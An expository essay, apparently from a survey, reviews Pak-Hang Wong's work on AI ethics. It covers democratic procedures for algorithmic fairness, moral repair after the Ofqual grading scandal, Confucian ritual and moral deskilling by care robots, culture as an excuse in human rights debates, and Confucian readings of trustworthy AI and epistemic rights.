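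Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, complain that Wong and others say much more about how to democratise AI than about why. They argue for democratising it whether or not that improves results, because developers who ignore the people their systems affect aren't treating those people as equals. They cite studies in which people were more satisfied with a decision, even one that went against them, when they thought the process was fair. Wong could easily accept this argument, since he already links respect to the exchange of reasons.

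In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) rejects the call for broad and direct public participation in governing AI. But Lin argues in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (2024) that this objection is mainly about elections and counting votes. If so, it doesn't apply to Wong, who also thinks counting preferences isn't enough.

Lin is more hopeful about "mini-publics", in which randomly selected people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving advice. In 2019 a British research institute convened two such citizens' juries on how much of an AI system's accuracy to give up for explanations of its decisions. These juries are close to what Wong's framework would need in practice. But Lin asks who chooses the questions and whether governments and companies will follow advice they dislike. She warns of "democracy washing", where the label "democratizing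 AI" protects a company's practices from scrutiny. Wong's regulative condition is a partial answer, but Lin also points out that regulators can come to serve the industries they oversee.

Green's objection is more fundamental. He groups Wong with those who respond to the impossibility result by choosing some definitions of fairness over others, and he thinks this approach is too narrow. A perfect version of the tool in the example would flag 500 people in group A, 300 in group B and nobody by mistake. It would satisfy both separation and sufficiency, but it would still lead a court to jail more people from group A. If past discrimination explains why that group reoffends more, the court would be making the injustice worse.

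Green would rather change what happens before and after the prediction. Better access to education and housing can reduce the difference between the groups. Courts can also respond to high risk with support instead of detention. He notes that several places stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. In his view, democratic decisions must also cover these policies and whether to use an algorithm at all.

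This criticism is fair. Wong explicitly sets aside the question of which uses of algorithms are permissible, so a panel could debate error rates and meet all four of his conditions without asking whether courts should jail people for crimes they might commit. But the conditions don't prevent the panel from asking. Green also admits that people will disagree about which inequalities are unjust and which reforms to try, and he wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say in these questions. He therefore needs a fair procedure too, and Wong's is a reasonable candidate.

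*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025), a chapter that isn't a reply to Wong, argues that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the people in it, and can't be determined from the algorithm's statistics. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges elsewhere. Within any one county, the two groups saw similar increases in release. No choice of fairness measure inside the algorithm would have revealed this.

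Narayanan agrees with Wong that disputes over how much inequality to accept belong in democratic politics, but his chapter suggests two difficulties for Wong. One comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought people discover how they rank their values only by comparing actual policies. If he was right, asking the public to choose a fairness measure in the abstract won't work well, and a panel should look at who would go to jail under each option. Wong's demand for plain-language explanations would help with that comparison.

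The public may also not want what fairness researchers want. Narayanan notes that redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States. Badano's condition would give the worst-off some protection from an unsympathetic majority, but members of that majority could then object that the rules had fixed the outcome before the discussion began. Wong has to choose how far the procedure should restrict its possible outcomes, but he doesn't do so in the manuscript.

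### Values in design and trustworthy AI

Wong's joint work in Hamburg also dealt with how to build and describe better systems. *Algorithmic Bias and the Value Sensitive Design Approach* (2020), written with Judith Simon and Gernot Rieder, is about a method that the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed. Designers who use it ask which values are at stake and for whom, study how people use and experience a technology, and examine how its technical features support or undermine those values. Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had also distinguished bias that comes from society, from technical choices, and from people using a system in new circumstances.

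Simon, Wong and Rieder think this older work can help researchers who study bias in machine learning. They conclude that people have a duty to deal with the social origins of bias as well as to correct the software, which brings them closer to Green than Wong's solo paper might suggest. A familiar weakness of the method is that it helps designers find out what different people value, but not whose values should take priority when they conflict. Accountability for reasonableness could fill this gap.

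*Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI* (2021), by the same three authors, examines the idea of trustworthy AI, a policy term for AI that deserves reliance. The term became prominent through the European Commission's 2019 expert guidelines, under which AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Philosophers usually distinguish trust from mere reliance. People rely on a ladder, and if it breaks they may feel betrayed by the manufacturer, but they can't sensibly feel betrayed by the ladder. "Trustworthy AI" could therefore mean just that a system works reliably, or it could be a claim about the people and institutions responsible for it. Wong later gave the term a Confucian reading.

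In the short essay *Thinking About "Ethics" in the Ethics of AI* (2020), Wong and Simon call for clearer language, warning that people will talk past each other unless they say what they mean by AI and which technology and use they have in mind. A self-driving car that can't avoid hitting someone raises the question of what it should do. With a program that ranks job applicants, it may matter more who chose the criteria and whether the applicants can challenge them.

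### Repairing the harm

This work is mainly about preventing harm. In *After Harm*, Wong and Rieder (2025) ask what should happen when prevention fails. The article appeared online in *Science and Engineering Ethics* on 18 September 2025, after Wong had moved to Hong Kong Baptist University and Rieder to the University of Bergen. Wong and Rieder argue that no safeguard is perfect and that most guidelines treat redress as an afterthought. In June, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) had made a similar complaint in *What Comes After Harm?*, noting that researchers know much more about identifying harms than about what follows them.

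Wong and Rieder's main example is the grading scandal of 2020. After the pandemic stopped school exams in Britain, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades. After protests, the exam boards withdrew the algorithm's grades, including those of students abroad. Upol Ehsan and colleagues studied what happened in Bangladesh, where some schools teach for British qualifications. Students there still felt a "deep sense of injustice" after their grades improved. Many had blamed their teachers, who had no say in the algorithm. Some students later apologised, but the teachers still resented the boards for using them as "human shields". Ehsan and colleagues call such lasting effects an "algorithmic imprint".

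Wong and Rieder conclude that the usual remedies are incomplete. Shutting down a system prevents further harm but doesn't deal with the harm already done. Reversing a decision or paying compensation treats that harm as a loss, but the people harmed may also feel that someone has treated them as if they didn't matter.

The paper draws on the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker's account of moral repair. Walker holds that nobody can undo a wrong, so what matters is how people respond to it. Those responsible must accept responsibility and acknowledge to the victims what they did. The community must reaffirm the standards the wrongdoers broke, and when it ignores a victim's complaint, it causes what Walker calls a "second injury". People also need grounds for trust and hope that others will keep to those standards. Where possible, victims and wrongdoers should restore a decent relationship. In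 the Ofqual case, moral repair would mean public apologies to students and teachers, a promise that it won't happen again, and direct meetings with the people affected.

The Bangladesh study supports the claim that corrected grades weren't enough, but it doesn't show that an apology would have done better. Apologies are also easy to make, so a company might offer one to avoid paying. Wong and Rieder guard against this by asking for moral gestures in addition to compensation, and for a commitment to make amends.

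Their treatment of responsibility is less convincing. With complex systems it can be hard to say who is to blame, a problem philosophers call the "responsibility gap". Wong and Rieder tentatively propose "communal responsibility": when individual responsibility is unclear or insufficient, the community must support the victims and reaffirm its standards. The idea is humane because victims shouldn't have to wait for experts to agree on who was at fault, but it could benefit companies that have themselves made responsibility unclear.

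It is also unclear which community they mean. The Bangladeshi students and the British exam boards didn't obviously belong to the same one. People in Dhaka could comfort the students and take their complaint seriously, but they couldn't promise on the boards' behalf that the next grades would be fair.

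## How does he bring Confucian thought and cultural difference into AI ethics?

Walker holds that moral repair needs standards a community can reaffirm. Much of Wong's Confucian work is about where people get such standards and how the standards change when machines enter everyday life. His early papers relied on the ideas of Dao, harmony and personhood. By 2019 he had concluded that such work left out *li*, or ritual, which several scholars regard as what sets Confucian ethics apart.

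### Ritual

Li is the Confucian term for the shared forms of conduct through which people express and train moral attitudes. It covers funerals and sacrifices, but also how to dress, greet a guest or sit down. According to the *Analects*, Confucius would not sit unless his mat was straight.

In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, Wong argues that a Confucian ethics of technology is incomplete without li, and he counts his own 2012 article among the incomplete attempts. (The details here follow his manuscript, which he revised substantially for *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Technology*.) People in most traditions could accept harmony as an aim, for example, but a carer would still need instructions on how to speak to a patient, which li contains.

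Wong's case for caring about such details comes from the American philosopher Joel Kupperman, who complained that his colleagues practised "big moment ethics". They studied rare dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, and assumed that people may do as they like in most of ordinary life. Kupperman thought that the way people do things also matters morally. A child who mumbles "thank you" after a reminder says the right words but conveys no gratitude. Similarly, according to the *Analects*, feeding one's parents isn't enough, because people feed their dogs and horses too.

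Ritual helps people understand one another. In some communities people ask for help openly, while in others they think it rude to ask and rely on their neighbours to notice. Someone used to open requests may ignore a neighbour in trouble without meaning any harm. Ritual also trains the people who practise it. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, thought people were naturally inclined to selfishness, and that ritual restrains their desires and strengthens feelings that are too weak. They have to practise it physically, much as tennis players have to practise their strokes as well as learn the rules. Graceful behaviour is also pleasant to be around, which makes conflict less likely.

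Wong would therefore judge a technology partly by comparing how people behave when using it with how their community already shows care and respect. He discusses Ike Kamphof's research on carers who monitored elderly people at home with motion sensors. The carers found ways of using the sensors that respected their clients' privacy. Wong admires the research but thinks it leaves out the wider community. He would also ask how people in that community normally show care, and whether the clients recognise the new routine as care. On this view, it matters whether a carer who can now check on a screen how a client's night went still asks the client about it, as she used to.

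Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley had argued that a robot needs no inner feelings to care for someone, only the right gestures and words, since overworked human carers also have to pretend at times. Wong agrees, provided the gestures fit the community's rituals and the patient sees them as care. This is hard to reconcile with the passage about dogs and horses, where the complaint is that respect is missing, because a robot that bows has no respect to express. Wong could reply that the shared meaning of the gesture is enough. But then a child who faked gratitude well would also have done everything required, even though Wong cared about style because it reveals people's attitudes.

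### Machines and moral skill

Wong is more worried about robots in *Rituals and Machines* (2019). He starts from the American philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of moral deskilling. Vallor thinks people acquire virtues much as they acquire practical skills, by repeated practice with feedback. Nurses learn to comfort patients by comforting them, so if robots take over that work, fewer people will learn how.

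A more familiar case is voice assistants, which obey users however rude they are. Some writers fear that children who get used to this will start ordering people around too. Wong cites press articles for this rather than studies, so the example illustrates the danger but does not show that it is real.

Vallor proposes preserving the opportunity to practise. For instance, a robot could lift patients and leave nurses more time and energy to look after them. Wong agrees but thinks the right response depends on how people become virtuous. He compares three accounts of how they do, which the philosopher Nancy Snow distinguished.

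On the "folk" account, virtue is a by-product of doing something else well. Teachers who want to be good at their job have to grade fairly, and in time they become fair. Wong objects that this gives people no reason to keep practising once a machine does the job better. On the skill account, which he attributes to Vallor, people train their virtues deliberately, as chess players do their game. This explains why losing the skill is bad even if the machine works well. But Wong thinks it makes deskilling look like the fault of users who chose the wrong device or designers who built it, when neither group is as free to choose as this implies.

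In Snow's Confucian account, people become virtuous by living in a community whose rituals express its values. Deskilling is therefore a loss to the whole community. If people stop performing their rituals of care, they may also lose their sense of what counts as caring.

Wong's remedy is to "ritualize" machines by designing them around people's existing rituals. He adapts three rules for robots from the philosopher JeeLoo Liu. A robot must do its assigned job, it must avoid doing what people would most dislike when it has other options, and it must help people become better and refuse to help them do wrong. Wong uses li, or ritual, to make the first and third rules more specific. A community's rituals of care show which tasks people should keep for themselves, and the robot should help them perform those tasks. He borrows an everyday example from the designer Kristina Niedderer, a mobile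 phone that "shouts back" when its owner talks too loudly in public. A voice assistant that waited for a child to say "please" would work similarly.

Wong admits that his advice overlaps with Vallor's. The two would disagree more clearly about a robot that keeps an old man company so well that his children stop visiting. If the children have plenty of other chances to practise kindness, they may not lose any moral skill. Wong can still say something has gone wrong, because visiting is part of being someone's son or daughter.

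But rituals also determine who does the work. By custom, many families expect a daughter-in-law to nurse her husband's parents, and a rule that keeps robots out of such roles would leave that work to her. Wong says that people can improvise on li and make exceptions to it. He also acknowledges that a complete theory would have to explain why li has authority, especially over people who aren't Confucians, and how it can change. Without that explanation, he has no test for telling which rituals are worth protecting and which it would be better to let robots end.

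New technology may also change life so much that old rituals no longer apply. Wong gives two answers, which he calls "far from satisfactory". The first is that people have updated their rituals before. The second is that a change radical enough to undermine ritual would challenge other moral standards too. The second answer is weak, because someone who holds that we shouldn't cause needless suffering can apply that principle to a completely new machine, while a ritual has to develop over time.

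### From one paper to a field

Wong edited *Harmonious Technology* with Tom Wang to get other philosophers to work on these questions. Their introduction argues that the ethics of technology relies mostly on Western philosophy and needs a "multicultural turn". The publisher's description similarly notes that technology is global and that systematic work from other traditions is rare. The book's six chapters include a reprint of Wong's 2012 article and essays on ritual, the moral education of engineers, and consent to decisions involving AI. In the epilogue, the editors conclude that all the contributors share a distinctively Confucian understanding of the person, and that a Confucian ethics of technology aims at harmonious technology and harmonious ways of using it.

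Wong and a co-author later found this approach too limited. In *Images, Moral Feelings, and Rites* (2025), they observe that most work on non-Western traditions applies a tradition's values to technology without asking how the tradition understands technology itself. They revive three early Confucian ideas: that people create implements from images, that things can evoke moral feelings, and that implements can embody rites. Wearing mourning clothes, for example, can stir grief as well as display it. On this view, objects were already part of moral training in early Confucian thought.

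### When culture becomes an excuse

Taking other traditions seriously raises a political problem, which Wong has approached from both sides. In *Responsible Innovation for Decent Nonliberal Peoples* (2016), written while he was a lecturer at Hang Seng Management College in Hong Kong, he worried about Western countries imposing their values. Responsible innovation is a policy idea, popular in Europe and the United States, that researchers and companies should consider the social and ethical effects of new technology early and involve the public. "Decent" nonliberal peoples, in Rawls's sense, lack liberal democracy but respect basic human rights and consult their members. Wong argued that basing responsible innovation only on liberal democratic values creates a dilemma for these peoples, who must, roughly, either accept values they don't hold or do without the guidance.

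In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), he takes up the opposite danger, that governments or companies will cite culture to escape ethical demands. They can do this in two ways. For example, if parents object to cameras that track pupils' attention at school, the company selling them may say that people in that country don't value privacy, or that they do but value guidance from the authorities more.

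One response is to appeal to human rights. Donahoe and Metzger argue that the human rights framework already has broad legitimacy, whereas companies' own AI guidelines fall far short of worldwide support. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to privacy, so the company couldn't simply dismiss privacy as a foreign preference.

Wong found that supporters of a human rights approach to AI had mostly neglected cultural differences, which surprised him because human rights theorists had debated them for decades. Charles Taylor, for example, hoped that societies could agree on the same rights while justifying them from their own traditions. Some supporters did address the issue. In *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha considers the objection that human rights are too Western and individualistic, but still defends them as a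 moral compass for AI.

Wong wants to keep human rights, but he argues that their supporters need to take account of cultural values for two reasons. The philosophical reason is that their theory is incomplete until they explain what role culture plays, even if it plays none. The practical reason is that rights may be hard to apply in places where people understand or rank values differently.

This sensible amendment could make the excuse harder to use. If parents can defend their children's privacy with values their neighbours already hold, officials can't call the complaint foreign. But the amendment also lets officials accept the right to privacy and then say that "privacy, as we understand it" permits the cameras, so its effect depends largely on who interprets the culture.

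Wong returned to the subject in *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025), after human rights had become more central to debates about AI. The chapter examines the problems that local values raise for human rights approaches and outlines possible responses and open questions.

In *Three Challenges for a Global AI Ethics*, Wong's former Twente colleague Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) accepts Wong's criticism and takes it further, arguing that cultures that put the community first may give individual rights little importance. He doesn't think appealing to human dignity solves the problem either, since people have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. He prefers the ethical pluralism of Ess and Capurro, who wanted cultures to find common ground through continuing dialogue.

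But Coeckelbergh doubts that current politics will allow such a dialogue. Governments want control over their own data and infrastructure, nationalists distrust international bodies, and the United States and the European Union invoke human rights while competing with China. He suggests that if moral arguments fail, states might still agree on minimal rules out of self-interest, because uncontrolled rivalry would leave them all worse off.

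Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors are more optimistic about cooperation between East Asia and the West. They think more of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding, rather than fundamental disagreement, than people often realize, and that countries can sometimes agree on practical measures without sharing a philosophy. For example, Western commentators have described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, when it was a collection of separate schemes. They also tend to assume that China cares little about privacy, although its regulators have banned more than 100 apps for violating users' privacy.

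These examples help Wong, because the claim that a culture lacks some value is partly factual and may be false. But they don't answer Coeckelbergh, since a government that benefits from an exaggerated contrast between East and West has little reason to correct it, and rules that restrain companies may leave the state free to watch people.

### Trust and knowledge

Wong has also used Confucian ideas to revise two concepts in AI policy, the first of which is trustworthy AI. In *Confucian 'Trustworthy AI'*, Wong (2025) criticizes philosophers for using a "thin and acultural" idea of trust, which makes the term ambiguous when people from different cultures use it. He draws on the Confucian view of trustworthiness, whose key term is *xin*.

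In the *Analects*, xin is mainly a quality of people who keep their word. It also matters in politics. Confucius said a government should give up weapons first and then food, but not the people's trust. Many accounts of trustworthy AI list properties a system should have, such as safety and transparency. Xin draws attention to the people behind the system. A hospital could install an accurate diagnostic program and still lack xin if it promised patients that a doctor would check every result and then quietly stopped the checks. A Western philosopher could also condemn the broken promise, so the difference is partly one of emphasis, but the Confucian version makes it harder for an organisation to call its AI trustworthy on technical grounds alone.

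The second concept is epistemic rights, which protect people as knowers. In *Epistemic Rights as Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wong responds to the philosopher Mathias Risse, who proposes these rights as a new generation of human rights. Risse thinks people now live largely by seeking, revealing and carrying information, and that existing human rights don't adequately protect them in these roles. According to *Dr. Pak-Hang Wong Delivered a Lecture on Epistemic Rights*, UIC's report on a December 2024 talk, Risse considers people both as knowers and as known by others, individually and in groups. For example, someone who looks up a symptom online is a knower, and becomes known when the site records the search.

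Wong finds Risse's account compelling but thinks Risse is too quick to claim that it is universal. He also thinks it focuses on propositional knowledge, the kind people can state in a sentence. For Confucians, knowledge also includes what people learn through practice and show by acting well in a particular situation, such as how to comfort a grieving friend. This broader view lets Wong identify harms that don't involve false or missing information. For example, an app might show a teenager only accurate information and still keep her so anxious that she can't judge how her friends feel about her.

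According to UIC, the rights he derives include education, freedom from emotional and psychological interference, ethically designed digital infrastructure and ethical control of collected data. These add usefully to Risse's account, but "interference" would need a careful definition, since a sad film also affects people's emotions.

### Whose Confucianism?

Critics can object that "Confucian values" are too varied to guide policy. Mencius thought human nature was good, Xunzi thought it was bad, and their successors have disagreed about much else. Wong acknowledges these disagreements and doesn't claim to have found the correct interpretation. In his work on ritual, he says he wants only a "workable" idea of li that can improve the ethics of technology. This is a fair answer from a philosopher offering ideas, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to choose between workable ideas that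 conflict.

A more serious worry is that the values are too useful to states. Xiaorong Li's *"Asian Values" and the Universality of Human Rights* describes how leaders in East and Southeast Asia in the 1990s cited Asia's differences from the West to demand special treatment of their human rights records. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) notes that governments rarely defend killing or slavery on cultural grounds, and that culture matters more for rights that lack universal agreement. Many disputes about AI and privacy involve rights of the latter kind. Harmony already has a special place in official Chinese discussions of AI ethics, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation.

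Wong published *AI for Social Good, AI for Datong* in 2021, when the journal listed him as an AI and data specialist at the H&M Group in Sweden. *Datong*, or "great harmony", is an ideal from the *Book of Rites*, which describes an age when the able governed and people cared for other families' old and young as well as their own. The Chinese government and Chinese technology companies say they want to use AI for good, as Google and Microsoft do. Critics have questioned whether such programmes are feasible or desirable, especially in liberal democracies. Wong argues that Confucian philosophy has the resources to answer these criticisms in China.

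A government could welcome that conclusion, but datong is a demanding standard, and citizens could also use it to ask whether a surveillance system helps care for the old and the young or mainly protects officials. Wong's insistence that culture must not serve as an excuse supports this kind of scrutiny.

His list of epistemic rights is harder to defend on this point because it includes a right to a good and healthy epistemic environment "guided by Confucian values". A user could invoke this right to demand protection from manipulative apps, but a censor could also invoke it to justify deleting that user's posts. To rule out the censor's interpretation, Wong would have to say who may guide this environment and how users could challenge them.
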